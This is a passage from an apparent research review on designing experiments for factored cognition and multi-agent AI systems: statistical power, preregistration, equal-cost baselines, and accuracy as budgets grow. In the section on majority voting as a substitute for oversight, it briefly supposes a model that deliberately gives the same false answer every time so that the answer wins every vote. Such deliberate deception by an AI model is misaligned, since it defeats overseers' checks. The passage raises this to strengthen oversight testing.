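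The Wilson intervals for accuracy are 41% to 68% at depth 0, 51% to 76% at depth 1 and 55% to 80% at depth 2. If the depths were separate samples, the interval for the difference between depths 1 and 2 would run from 14 points in favour of depth 1 to 23 points in favour of depth 2. Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, and the commenter Wei Dai replied that they did not seem very conclusive. That is right for the comparison between depths, and Ought also wrote that its results do not show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly.

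#### How many trees a comparison needs

Suppose the true accuracies are 65% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, an experiment with different claims at each depth needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,400

trees per depth, 28 times as many as Ought had. With 49 trees per depth, an experimenter could reliably detect only a gap of about 23 points.

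Using the same claims at both depths reduces the number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why for two models that answer the same questions. If both find the same questions hard, the difficulty of the questions cancels out when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the required number depends on s, the share of claims that exactly one of the two depths gets right:

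n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − 0.05²) / 0.05²

| Share of claims that only one depth gets right | Claims needed to detect five points |
|---|---|
| 44% (the depths' errors are unrelated) | 1,374 |
| 30% | 934 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 10% | 306 |

Ought prepared each claim at every depth, so its design was paired, but its tables report only totals. Anyone can calculate s from the published data, and it would be the most useful number for planning a larger experiment.

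The analysis also has to use the pairing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared methods in simulations with samples below 100 and recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test for paired right-or-wrong data. McNemar's test ignores the claims on which both depths are right or both are wrong. Suppose that, out of 49 claims, only depth 2 is right on 12 and only depth 1 is right on four. If the depths were equally good, each of these 16 claims would be equally likely to favor either depth. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.077, while the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.049. An experimenter using a 0.05 threshold could therefore reach either conclusion by choosing the test after seeing the data.

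Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval for the size of a paired difference, which in this example runs from about zero to 31 points. He strongly advises against using the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, for confidence intervals on fewer than 100 items.

#### More ratings are not more trees

The 1,552 ratings at depth 2 concern only 49 claims, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,552. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost (2026)* describes a similar problem in an experiment that ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each. Runs of the same task were so alike that the 468 runs carried about as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones, depending on the model and the outcome. In the worst case, running each task 13 times gave hardly more information than running it once.

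Repetition helps up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluation with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if it answers ten times. Even unlimited repetition would only lower this to about 6.6 points, because the choice of questions still adds noise. At exactly four ratings per step, the 1,552 ratings would have covered about 92 trees instead of 49, but each verdict would have been less reliable. One could measure how much less by randomly dropping published ratings until four remain for each step, then recalculating the accuracy.

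Several claims about one review give less information than the same number of claims about different reviews. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with many questions per passage. Ought avoided this problem by writing only one claim per review.

### Settings chosen after seeing the data

If the percentile and the threshold can each be any whole percentage, there are about 10,000 combinations, and the one with the highest score can look much better than it is because of luck. Suppose ten settings would each be right 60% of the time in the long run. On 49 trees, each score would typically differ from 60% by about seven points by chance, and the best of ten independent scores would average about 71%. Real settings use the same ratings, so their scores aren't independent and the inflation would be smaller, but Ought searched many more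 than ten settings.

The chosen settings may also partly reflect luck. As depth increased, the best percentile went from the 72nd to the 30th to the 1st, and the best threshold went from 59% to 69% to 23%. Some change is reasonable because deeper trees have more steps that can fail, but judges at depth 1 and at the lower steps of depth 2 did nearly the same job, which was to rate a claim based on short quotes.

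*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of bias with real data. It pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies and treated them as the whole population, in which the best cutoff score for the questionnaire was 8. It then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and picked the best cutoff for each sample.

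| Sample size | Overstatement of sensitivity, best cutoff in the sample | Same, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | −0.1 points |

Sensitivity is the medical term for recall. In samples of 100, the best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and it was 8 in only 17% of them. Fixing the cutoff in advance removed nearly all the bias, even in the smallest samples. The questionnaire requires choosing only one setting, while Ought had to choose two for each depth.

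The remedy is to choose the settings on some trees and measure accuracy on others. Splitting 49 trees in half would leave so few for testing that the interval would extend about 18 percentage points on either side of the estimate. For a dataset this small, the analyst can leave out one tree, choose the settings on the other 48, judge the tree left out, and repeat this for every tree. No tree then influences the settings used to judge it. The result would still be exploratory, because the researchers had already seen the data when they decided what to analyse.

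### A procedure for the next experiment

Ought itself listed most of the problems above, as well as judges at different depths seeing different amounts of text, contamination between steps, and faults in the experts' claims. Experimenters could turn its list into a procedure and follow the steps in this order.

1. They write the final instructions for judges after a pilot and do not change them afterwards. If a change becomes unavoidable, they treat all earlier ratings as part of the pilot.
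2. They randomly set aside some claims, for example 50, for tuning. Judges rate these first, at every depth.
3. They fix the number of ratings per step and decide which ones count if extra ratings come in, for example the first five.
4. They use the tuning claims to choose a percentile and a threshold for each depth, with the same criterion, such as the highest recall with at most 5% of false claims accepted. They also estimate s and calculate how many test claims they need.
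5. They name one main comparison, one measure and one statistical test, and register the plan before anyone rates a test claim.
6. Judges rate the test claims, and the experimenters report the result whichever way it comes out.

The third step matters most when the rule uses a low percentile. Suppose judges give a valid step a very low rating 5% of the time, and one such rating is enough to reject it. A true claim with four steps then passes 44% of the time with four judges per step, but only 13% with ten. In Ought's data, some steps had exactly four ratings and others had more, so the rule was stricter for some trees than others.

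Naming one main comparison also avoids the false positives that come from testing several. Three depths allow three comparisons, and testing each at the 5% level can raise the chance of at least one false positive to nearly 15%. *evalci (2026)*, which presents a software library for such analyses, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

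#### What to register

When language models act as judges, the plan has to cover more choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that includes the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the randomness settings and the rules for handling refused or malformed answers. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, to show how much such choices matter. Depending on the version, models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

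Vaccaro argues that preregistration matters more when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and report the one that worked. She is answering the objection that preregistering such experiments is pointless because anyone can rerun them. Publishing the code does not solve the problem, because it shows only the final version. Researchers could also explore first and register afterwards, so her template includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot. They can still lie, but honest answers will give readers a much better idea of how much searching preceded the result.

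The template also allows the design to change according to rules written in advance. In a decomposition experiment, for example, the experimenters might plan to switch to a backup set of harder claims if judges at depth 1 get more than 90% of the tuning claims right.

If models supply the ratings, a significance test on the raw scores can give a false result even when the models agree closely with people. Arawjo found that for ratings on a five-point scale, this risk was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because accurate judges add little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one condition looks significant. Experimenters should therefore correct the model's scores at each depth with a random sample of human ratings, as Kim does.

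Finally, the plan should state how deviations from it will affect the claims. *What Does a Harness Repair? (2026)* reports a study of a language model whose preregistration had an unusually strict rule that any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, and the paper draws no confirmatory verdict from that study. This rule prevents experimenters from explaining deviations away, but it would be too harsh for an experiment with dozens of human judges over several months, where someone will almost certainly miss a session or rate the wrong step. Experimenters could instead list the deviations that would make the main result lose its confirmatory status, such as a change in the threshold, the instructions or the number of ratings per step, and report any others without changing that status.

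## Counting cost and choosing a fair comparison

A tree that beats one bounded worker may do so only because it uses more compute. Extra attempts help even when nobody divides the question. Suppose a model is right about a kind of true-or-false claim 60% of the time. If it answers five times, makes its mistakes independently and goes with the majority, a method called self-consistency, it will be right 68% of the time. With nine answers, that rises to 73%. A tree that scores 70% on the same claims beats one answer by ten points but loses to nine answers, which may use less compute than the tree.

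A decomposition experiment needs an equal-cost baseline, a system that answers the question without splitting it up and may use as many resources as the decomposition tree. The experimenter first has to decide which resources to count.

### Six resources

In the PACE framework, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that researchers should record for both systems.

| Resource | What to count | How the count can mislead |
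|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Reasoning before the final answer, over all calls | Leaves out everything the workers read |
| Total tokens | All input and output, over all calls and rounds | Some servers leave out text they stored from an earlier call |
| Money | Charges in dollars, where prices exist | Mixes the amount of work with each model's price |
| Delay | Either the time of all calls added up, or the wait until the final answer | Eighteen one-minute calls in three layers take 18 minutes or three |
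| Independent samples | Separate attempts that do not read each other | A long chain of calls can be a single sample |
| Tool calls | Searches, program runs and automatic checks | A system with a checker may win because of the checker |

Researchers compare these six resources one at a time because there is no agreed way to convert a minute of delay into web searches. They can rarely match all six, so PACE recommends choosing which ones to match before looking at any results. They should report any unmeasured resource as unknown, not zero.

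Differences in tools can make a comparison unfair. In one published comparison, a system scored 96.5% and its baseline scored 57.0%, but the two had different tools. If software checks the quotes in a decomposition tree, it should also check the quotes that the baseline's judges see.

### When a gain counts

Under PACE's rule of direction, a gain counts only against a baseline that used at least as much of each chosen resource. The gain is ruled out if a baseline used no more of each and did at least as well. For example, if tokens are the chosen resource and a tree uses 20,000 per question and gets 80% right, its gain counts only against a baseline that used at least 20,000 tokens per question and got less than 80% right.

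| Result of a vote among single answers | Conclusion about the tree |
|---|---|
| 81% with 15,000 tokens | No gain |
| 76% with 15,000 tokens | Open, because a larger vote might have caught up |
| 76% with 22,000 tokens | A gain over this vote |
| 83% with 30,000 tokens | Open, because the vote may have won by spending more |

The rule requires different evidence in each direction because a vote is only one way to work without decomposition. If a vote matches the tree for the same money, the tree was unnecessary, but a tree that beats the vote might still lose to another method that doesn't divide the task, such as one long chain of reasoning. The table also leaves out the uncertainty in the scores, so a real comparison needs a confidence interval for the difference.

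### Four types of baseline and an audit

PACE sorts baselines into four types by what the researchers matched. To see how much the choice of baseline matters, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reread the results of nine published studies, which covered 516 configurations of multi-agent systems.

| Type | Comparison system | Average lead of the multi-agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| A | One answer from one model | −3.2 points |
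| B | Several independent answers, usually with a vote, but no resource verified as equal | −5.1 points |
| C | A system with the same limit on a named resource, such as thinking tokens | −1.2 points |
| D | Accuracy measured over a range of budgets | +2.0 points |

The letters do not rank the baselines. Type C is based on two studies and type D on two configurations from one study, so differences between rows partly reflect which studies used which type.

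Five of the studies used both type A and type B, so the two can be compared directly. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 of 318 paired results, but 53 of those gains disappeared when it was compared with repeated sampling. Only about 15 of the 53 had been larger than chance would easily produce. The others were small enough that a bigger test might also have erased them.

Under the rule of direction, 356 of the 516 configurations showed no gain over their baseline, 51 showed a gain, and 109 were unresolved. These shares describe the nine studies, not multi-agent systems in general. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the configurations.

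One of the nine, a 2025 comparison of debate and voting by Choi, Zhu and Li, shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five models that debated for two rounds were right 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote among the debaters' initial answers, before they read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion lowered the group's accuracy by 3.2 points. The vote also took less computation, because the debate included generating those same five answers.

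Experimenters who run a debate can get this baseline without collecting more answers if they save the first round. In a tree, most workers answer subquestions and never attempt the root question, so the experimenters have to run a separate vote.

### How many single answers equal one debate

The size of a fair vote follows from counting tokens. Let a single answer cost c tokens to read the prompt and ℓ tokens to write. In a debate with K models and T rounds, each model reads the prompt and writes an answer in every round, which costs KT(c + ℓ) tokens. From the second round on, each model also reads what the other K − 1 models wrote in the previous round. That adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by c + ℓ, the cost of one answer, gives the number of single answers that cost as much as the debate:

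k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ)

With three models, two rounds and r = 0.5, k = 6 + 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 9. If the prompt and the answer are 500 tokens each, a single answer uses 1,000 tokens. The debate makes six calls, which use 6,000 tokens, and in the second round each of the three models also reads two 500-token messages, which adds 3,000 for a total of 9,000. A vote over three answers, one for each debater, would use only a third as many tokens as the debate.

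The cost grows quickly with more models and rounds. At the same r, five models in three rounds cost as much as 35 answers, or about 53 if every model rereads the whole history instead of only the last round.

#### A test at equal tokens

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi made this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
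| Vote of 16 answers | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate among five copies, three rounds | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Mixture of agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |

Debate scored 16 points higher than a single answer, but the vote did slightly better than debate with 29% fewer tokens. The interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points against debate to 3.5 points in its favour. This rules out a large advantage for debate but does not show that the two methods are equal. Debate used as many tokens as 22 answers, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi afterwards extended the pool of answers to 24. The estimate for a vote using as many tokens as debate rose to 59.3%.

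The single answer scored low partly because of its format. On 16% of the questions, the scoring program could not find an answer in the model's text and marked it wrong, compared with 7% of the answers in the vote.

In the mixture of agents, five copies of the model each read a first set of answers and wrote a new one, and a final call combined the results. The calls form a small tree, although each one saw the whole question. The mixture scored 7.2 points lower than an equally expensive vote (interval 2.8 to 11.8 points).

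Debate also made errors harder to notice. The debaters ended up all agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. An overseer who rechecks an answer only when the models disagree would miss all of these errors.

The test also shows why the formula is better for planning than for the final comparison. The debaters wrote about 420 tokens per call, roughly half of the 874 tokens used per answer in the vote, so the formula predicts that the debate should use as many tokens as about 34 answers. The recorded total was equivalent to 22 answers. The debaters may have received shortened messages, or the server may have left stored text out of its count. Experimenters should count the tokens themselves from the saved text of every call.

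Reading can also leave less room for reasoning. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study models that do both within one fixed window of tokens. Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens, the question takes 200 and fixed instructions take 100. A model working alone has 1,700 tokens left for reasoning, while a debater who reads four messages of 300 tokens has 500. With five open models on four reasoning tasks, voting matched or beat debate at 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly ahead at 0.5%. The difference was largest when the window was tight and nearly disappeared when it was loose. A worker who combines many replies in a tree also has fewer tokens left for reasoning.

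### From debates to trees

Most of the audited systems are debates, in which every model sees the whole question and all the evidence. Trees also need an equal-cost baseline, because any system that makes more calls might do better only because of the extra calls. The size of the debaters' deficit is less likely to apply to trees, since the workers in a tree read different things.

The cost of a tree is the total number of characters its workers read and write. For example, the 18 workers in the tree that answers a question about a 5,000-character review each read at most 400 characters and write 100. They read the review and 1,700 characters of each other's reports, and write 1,800 characters, for a total of 8,500. A lone worker under the same limits reads and writes 500 characters, so the tree's total equals that of 17 lone workers. One worker who reads the whole review and writes 100 characters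 has a total of only 5,100.

A reader with the full review sees more than the tree's final worker and costs less, so the tree has little chance of winning at equal cost. The experimenters withhold the full review from the workers on purpose, so the full reader sets the ceiling. The equal-cost baseline should instead use workers with the same limits as those in the tree. For example, 17 people could each read the best 400 characters of evidence and vote.

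Such a vote is sometimes too easy to beat. In the Hidden Profile test, where every partial view favoured the wrong candidate, a vote of 30 views was right 1% of the time. Beating a vote like that is weak evidence that a tree works well unless the tree also comes close to the ceiling.

Splitting a task can also save tokens, because a model rereads its own history at each step of a long task. According to *When to Use Subagents* (2026), a correct split never increases this rereading if the designer knows all the steps beforehand. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each adds 500 tokens. One model rereads 95,000 tokens. Four workers taking five steps each reread a total of 20,000, or 27,500 if three of them each carry a 500-token summary of earlier work. In practice, designers have to guess the steps and may split the task in the wrong place.

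*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of the trade-off. In this model, decomposition outperforms a single agent only if the agent's total loss from long contexts exceeds the loss from a handoff between workers, and then only on tasks with enough steps.

Experiments with systems that split up tasks have gone both ways:

- In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a planner, an executor and a checker together solved 73.9% of a set of simulated household tasks. A single agent solved the same share with a half to a third of the computation.
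- *WybeCoder* (2026) tests models that write programs along with proofs that they are correct. Splitting the proof into subgoals helped Gemini 3 by a wide margin, but Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better working step by step.
- In *SwarmBench* (2026), an agent that could delegate to others beat a single agent on three of four kinds of task, even after the single agent had received the group's average budget for revising its work.
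- *AgentRadio* (2026) compares a coordinated team with the best of six independent runs on long tasks. With a DeepSeek model, the team solved 50.8% for $2.46 per task and the six runs 31.4% for $2.52.

The *AgentRadio* result meets PACE's standard for a gain, because the baseline spent slightly more than the team. But the team's agents stay aware of each other's work, so the result is better evidence for coordination than for isolated workers. In the same experiment, simply dividing the task among agents, which is closer to what a tree does, did about as well as the six runs for less than a third of their cost.

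Designers also use computation while searching for a good tree. A simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi picked the best of 20 designs that were all no better than the baseline. The winner looked like a real improvement 24.6% of the time, or 2.0% when tested on new questions, and the search raised total computation almost sixfold. The baseline should get a similar amount of tuning. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of tax decisions, avoids part of the problem by naming the design for its equal-token comparison before any results were in.

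### Minutes of judges, experts and tree builders

When people do the work, effort is measured in minutes instead of tokens. Six or more independent readers could have answered an SAT question in the time a group in Ought's Mosaic sessions needed for it.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) includes an equal-effort baseline for people. Two participants answered a multiple-choice question, two others each compared the answers and wrote a critique, and a fifth judged the critiques and gave a final answer. The baseline was a majority vote of five people who answered the question directly. Each task had 64 questions.

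| Task | One answer | Vote of five answers | Judge of two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |

The critiques beat one answer by 16 points on average but beat the vote by only 4.5, so extra effort accounts for over 70% of the apparent gain. The comparison assumes that every contribution takes equally long, and the recorded times roughly support this. On Chinese reading, five answers took 89 minutes in total, while two answers, two critiques and a final judgment took 74. The vote took more time than the critiques on four of the five tasks and about a minute less on mathematics. The critiques led the vote on all five tasks, but each lead is small enough to be chance. The final judge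 also saw everything the others had written, so this is layered review rather than factored cognition.

Ought's film-review experiment did not match judging effort across depths. An average claim received about 32 ratings at depth 2 and seven at depth 1. Depth 2 was four points more accurate, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would still be more accurate with equal effort. Collecting 32 ratings for each depth-1 argument would have matched the effort, although extra judges help little when the quotes are misleading.

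Adding up everyone's minutes can give a misleading total, because the participants stand for different parts of a real oversight system.

| Participant | Counterpart in real oversight | How to count the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The human overseer | Minutes per question, as the main human cost |
| Expert | The AI system | Separately, because a model would do this work |
| Tree builder | A model, or staff who design the procedure | Per question if every question needs a new tree, otherwise spread over all questions |
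| Oracle | The judges whose subtrees the oracle replaces | An estimate of the time those judges would have needed |

Suppose one expert takes 60 minutes to build an argument and another takes 20 minutes to write rebuttals. Four judges then each spend three minutes on each of five steps, or 60 minutes in total. The whole tree takes 140 minutes of people's time, including the 60 minutes from the judges, who are the overseers. Reading a 5,000-character review takes about four minutes, so nobody would use such a tree for real film reviews. But the same 60 minutes of judging would save a lot of time when checking a claim about material that takes a month to read.

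### Which cost to match

Researchers who want decomposition trees for oversight have a reason to reject comparisons at equal token counts. They want answers that a person can check, and they may gladly use more computation if it saves a reviewer an hour. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) makes a similar point about people who approve AI agents' actions. Their attention is finite, and every action referred to them uses some of it.

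Systems with similar accuracy can require very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews over 1,000 tasks.

Decomposition has saved reviewers time in at least one experiment. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 30 programmers repaired faulty programs written by a language model. In one condition, a model had first broken each program into smaller functions and described each one. Less experienced programmers needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to produce programs that passed 68% of the test cases. Decomposition made little difference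 on problems that took under 25 minutes without it.

To choose among possible decompositions, the researchers measured what they call assistive value, the quality of the program added up over the whole repair period:

assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ quality(t) dt

Here quality(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after t minutes, and T is the time allowed. Suppose a program passes half its tests until someone fixes it completely. Over 20 minutes, a fix at minute 10 gives a value of 15, and a fix at minute 18 gives 11. An experimenter could apply the same measure to judges by using the accuracy of their current verdict as the quality. Guessing is a poor substitute for measuring, since people who looked at two decompositions picked the more helpful one only 49.5% of the time.

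Each programmer in this experiment saw the whole program, so the result shows that dividing the work helps one reviewer, but not whether isolated reviewers could do the job. The minutes also exclude both the computation used to produce the decompositions and the human repairs that taught the model to produce them.

Wen, Lou and colleagues also had a language model write the answers and critiques, so the only human time needed was one person's. On hard mathematics questions, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time and took 23 minutes per question. When they judged critiques by a model with 72 billion parameters, they were right 70.3% of the time and took 21 minutes. This is a gain of over 26 points for about the same human time, but most of it came from the model's own ability, since the model scored between 62% and 64% without any human.

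Majority voting with the same token budget is also an odd substitute for oversight. If a model is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine independent samples is right only 27% of the time. If the model deliberately gives the same false answer every time, that answer wins every vote. A tree of judges is meant to catch such a model, but a comparison based on honest mistakes doesn't test whether it does.

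But small steps don't make a tree easy to check if people find some of them hard to judge, as Bowkis and colleagues warn. Anyone who defends an expensive tree as easier to check should measure how well people check it. One experiment could give two groups of reviewers 20 minutes per question. One group would see the tree, and the other would see the winner of a vote that cost the same, with one worked explanation and the number of votes for each answer. If half the answers were wrong, the experimenters could compare how many errors each group caught. The group shown the vote might do well, because reviewers could use disagreement among the answers to decide where to look.

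For claims about oversight, the overseer's time is the better resource to match, with tokens and money reported alongside it. An experiment meant to show that decomposition makes a model more capable has no human reviewer, so it should match tokens or money.

### The share of the gap that a tree recovers

A tree's lead over its floor means more when little room is left above it, so experimenters can express the lead as a share of the available room:

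share recovered = (tree − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 55% and a ceiling of 95%, a tree that scores 75% closes 20/40, or 50%, of the gap. If a vote that costs as much as the tree scores 65%, the experimenter can use that score as the floor instead, and the share falls to 10/30, or 33%. Reporting both figures shows how much of the tree's gain the extra spending would have achieved anyway.

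The result depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. In the programming experiment, less experienced programmers fully repaired 30.0% of the programs without decomposition and 63.3% with it, while experts without help repaired 56.7%. With those experts as the ceiling, decomposition closes 33.3/26.7, or 125%, of the gap, which means that the ceiling was too low. Experts who also had the decomposed programs repaired 90%, and with that ceiling the share is 56%.

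The share is also less certain than the accuracies used to compute it, because dividing by a small gap magnifies errors. In Ought's film-review data, the second layer raised accuracy from 65% to 69%, recovering 4/35, or 11%, of the gap to 100%. The interval around that difference is so wide that the share could be anywhere from −40% to 66%, even if the floor and ceiling were known exactly. With a floor of 75% and a ceiling of 85%, a three-point error in the tree's accuracy changes the share by 30 percentage points. Experimenters should therefore always report the floor, ceiling and tree accuracies with the share.

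## Measuring accuracy as the budget grows

A lone worker given more time eventually stops improving. Supporters of factored cognition expect a tree to keep improving beyond that point because it can always add workers, which is the main reason for dividing work. A comparison at one budget can miss this. A tree that loses at 1,000 tokens might win at 100,000, and a tree that wins at 1,000 might already have reached its limit. Experimenters therefore have to measure both systems at several budgets, which few of the studies in the PACE audit did.

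### Drawing the curve

Experimenters can plot accuracy against budget and space the budgets by doublings, because each extra token usually helps less than the one before it.

A tree has two budgets: a limit on each worker and a total for the whole tree. A test of factored cognition should keep the worker's limit fixed while the total grows, because if both grow, the larger tree may do better only because its workers read more. In the design of *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, the longest text that any one call sees corresponds to the worker's limit, and the complete record of the run corresponds to the total budget.

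Tokens are a good measure of the budget for models, and hours for people, because both a tree and a lone worker use them. The number of nodes works only if every node has the same limit. Depth is useful for comparing trees, but it doesn't apply to a lone worker, and a tree with three layers can have ten nodes or a hundred. The questions, the workers, their tools and the rule for combining judgments should stay the same at every budget.

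Suppose the first row below is the smallest budget and each later row has four times as much as the one before.

| Budget | Without decomposition | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 65% | 62% | 60% | 70% |
| 16 | 70% | 74% | 64% | 75% |
| 64 | 71% | 83% | 65% | 76% |

Tree A crosses the baseline and keeps improving after the baseline has levelled off, as supporters of factored cognition predict. Tree B levels off below the baseline, perhaps because its workers' messages lose information that extra workers can't restore. Tree C stays five points above the baseline. This gain is real, but it may come from something like clearer instructions, and it gives no reason to expect a larger lead from a larger tree. With 100 questions per budget, each accuracy estimate is uncertain by about nine points, so the experimenter needs many more questions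 to tell these patterns apart.

Measuring how people's accuracy grows with time is expensive, but one session can supply several points on the curve if a reader working alone gives their current answer after 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes. People may stick to an early answer, so a second group should answer only at the end, for comparison.

### A sweep from 100 to 10,000 tokens

Tran and Kiela drew such curves for language models. They set caps of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens on four models from three families: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue alone and in five arrangements that shared the same cap:

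- Sequential: a planner lists ordered steps, one worker handles each step, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- Parallel subtasks: a planner lists independent subtasks, and workers solve them at the same time.
- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- Debate: two workers answer the question and criticise each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several workers answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

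Only the first two divide the question, and even then every worker sees the original. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

| Cap | Single model | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
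| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

From 500 tokens upwards, the single model had the highest average. Between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, it beat the parallel subtasks in all 32 comparisons and the sequence in 30 of 32, losing the other two by 0.2 points. The sequence's curve is above the single model's at 100 tokens and below it afterwards, the opposite of the crossing that would favor decomposition.

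The sequence's early lead came mostly from Gemini. At a cap of 100 thinking tokens, the sequence beat the single model by an average of about 13 points with the two Gemini models and two points with the others. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% as a sequence and 36.8% alone, but Google's token counter recorded 281 thinking tokens for the sequence and 84 for the single model. Splitting 100 tokens among several workers probably gave each one less than Gemini's minimum budget. The workers in a sequence also write out their results for each other, and this text may serve as extra reasoning outside the cap.

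Tran and Kiela conclude that the single model was the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every budget except the smallest, but their tables contain some exceptions. On FRAMES with a cap of 500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% as a sequence and 60.0% alone, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. On MuSiQue, debate between copies of the same model beat the standard single model at all six caps.

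The reported intervals look unreliable. With 1,175 MuSiQue questions and 26% accuracy, sampling error alone gives an interval of about 2.5 points either side, but the reported interval for Qwen3-30B alone at 1,000 tokens is only 26.0% to 27.1%. A few intervals don't contain the accuracy they were reported for. The paired results are better evidence. At 1,000 tokens, the single Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 124 questions that the sequence got wrong, while the sequence correctly answered 72 that the single model got wrong. For Qwen3-30B the counts were 96 and 60. McNemar's test gives p-values of about 0.0002 and 0.004, so the single model's lead on MuSiQue is unlikely to be due to chance.

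Lost messages explain only some of the sequence's failures. Of the 124 questions that only the single Gemini model got right, the correct answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning for 23, but a worker or the aggregator then dropped it. For the other 101, the answer never appeared in the sequence's reasoning.

Each model also graded its own answers against the key. This shouldn't favour one arrangement much, but it makes accuracies hard to compare between models.

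### When the budget axis is wrong

A cap limits how much a model can think, but the model may use less than the cap. The table below gives the average number of thinking tokens Qwen3-30B used on MuSiQue, followed by its accuracy.

| Cap | Single model | Sequential | Parallel subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 916 / 26.0% | 907 / 22.9% | 986 / 20.7% |
| 2,000 | 1,345 / 27.1% | 1,383 / 22.9% | 1,882 / 23.4% |
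| 5,000 | 1,453 / 27.1% | 1,766 / 23.1% | 3,092 / 24.9% |
| 10,000 | 1,462 / 27.1% | 1,811 / 23.1% | 3,510 / 25.4% |

The parallel subtasks used more than twice as many tokens as the single model and still did worse, though they seem to be slowly catching up when the two are compared at the same token cap. The single model's accuracy levelled off, but it had almost stopped using additional tokens, so the plateau doesn't show what it could do with 10,000 tokens. An experimenter could find out by having the model keep answering until it has used the whole budget and then taking a majority vote.

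Gemini's budgets are even harder to interpret. According to Google's documentation, a model may use more or fewer tokens than its thinking budget. On MuSiQue with a cap of 10,000 tokens, Google's counter reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone. The visible reasoning had 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens, and was hardly longer than at a cap of 1,000. Tran and Kiela consider Google's count highly inflated.

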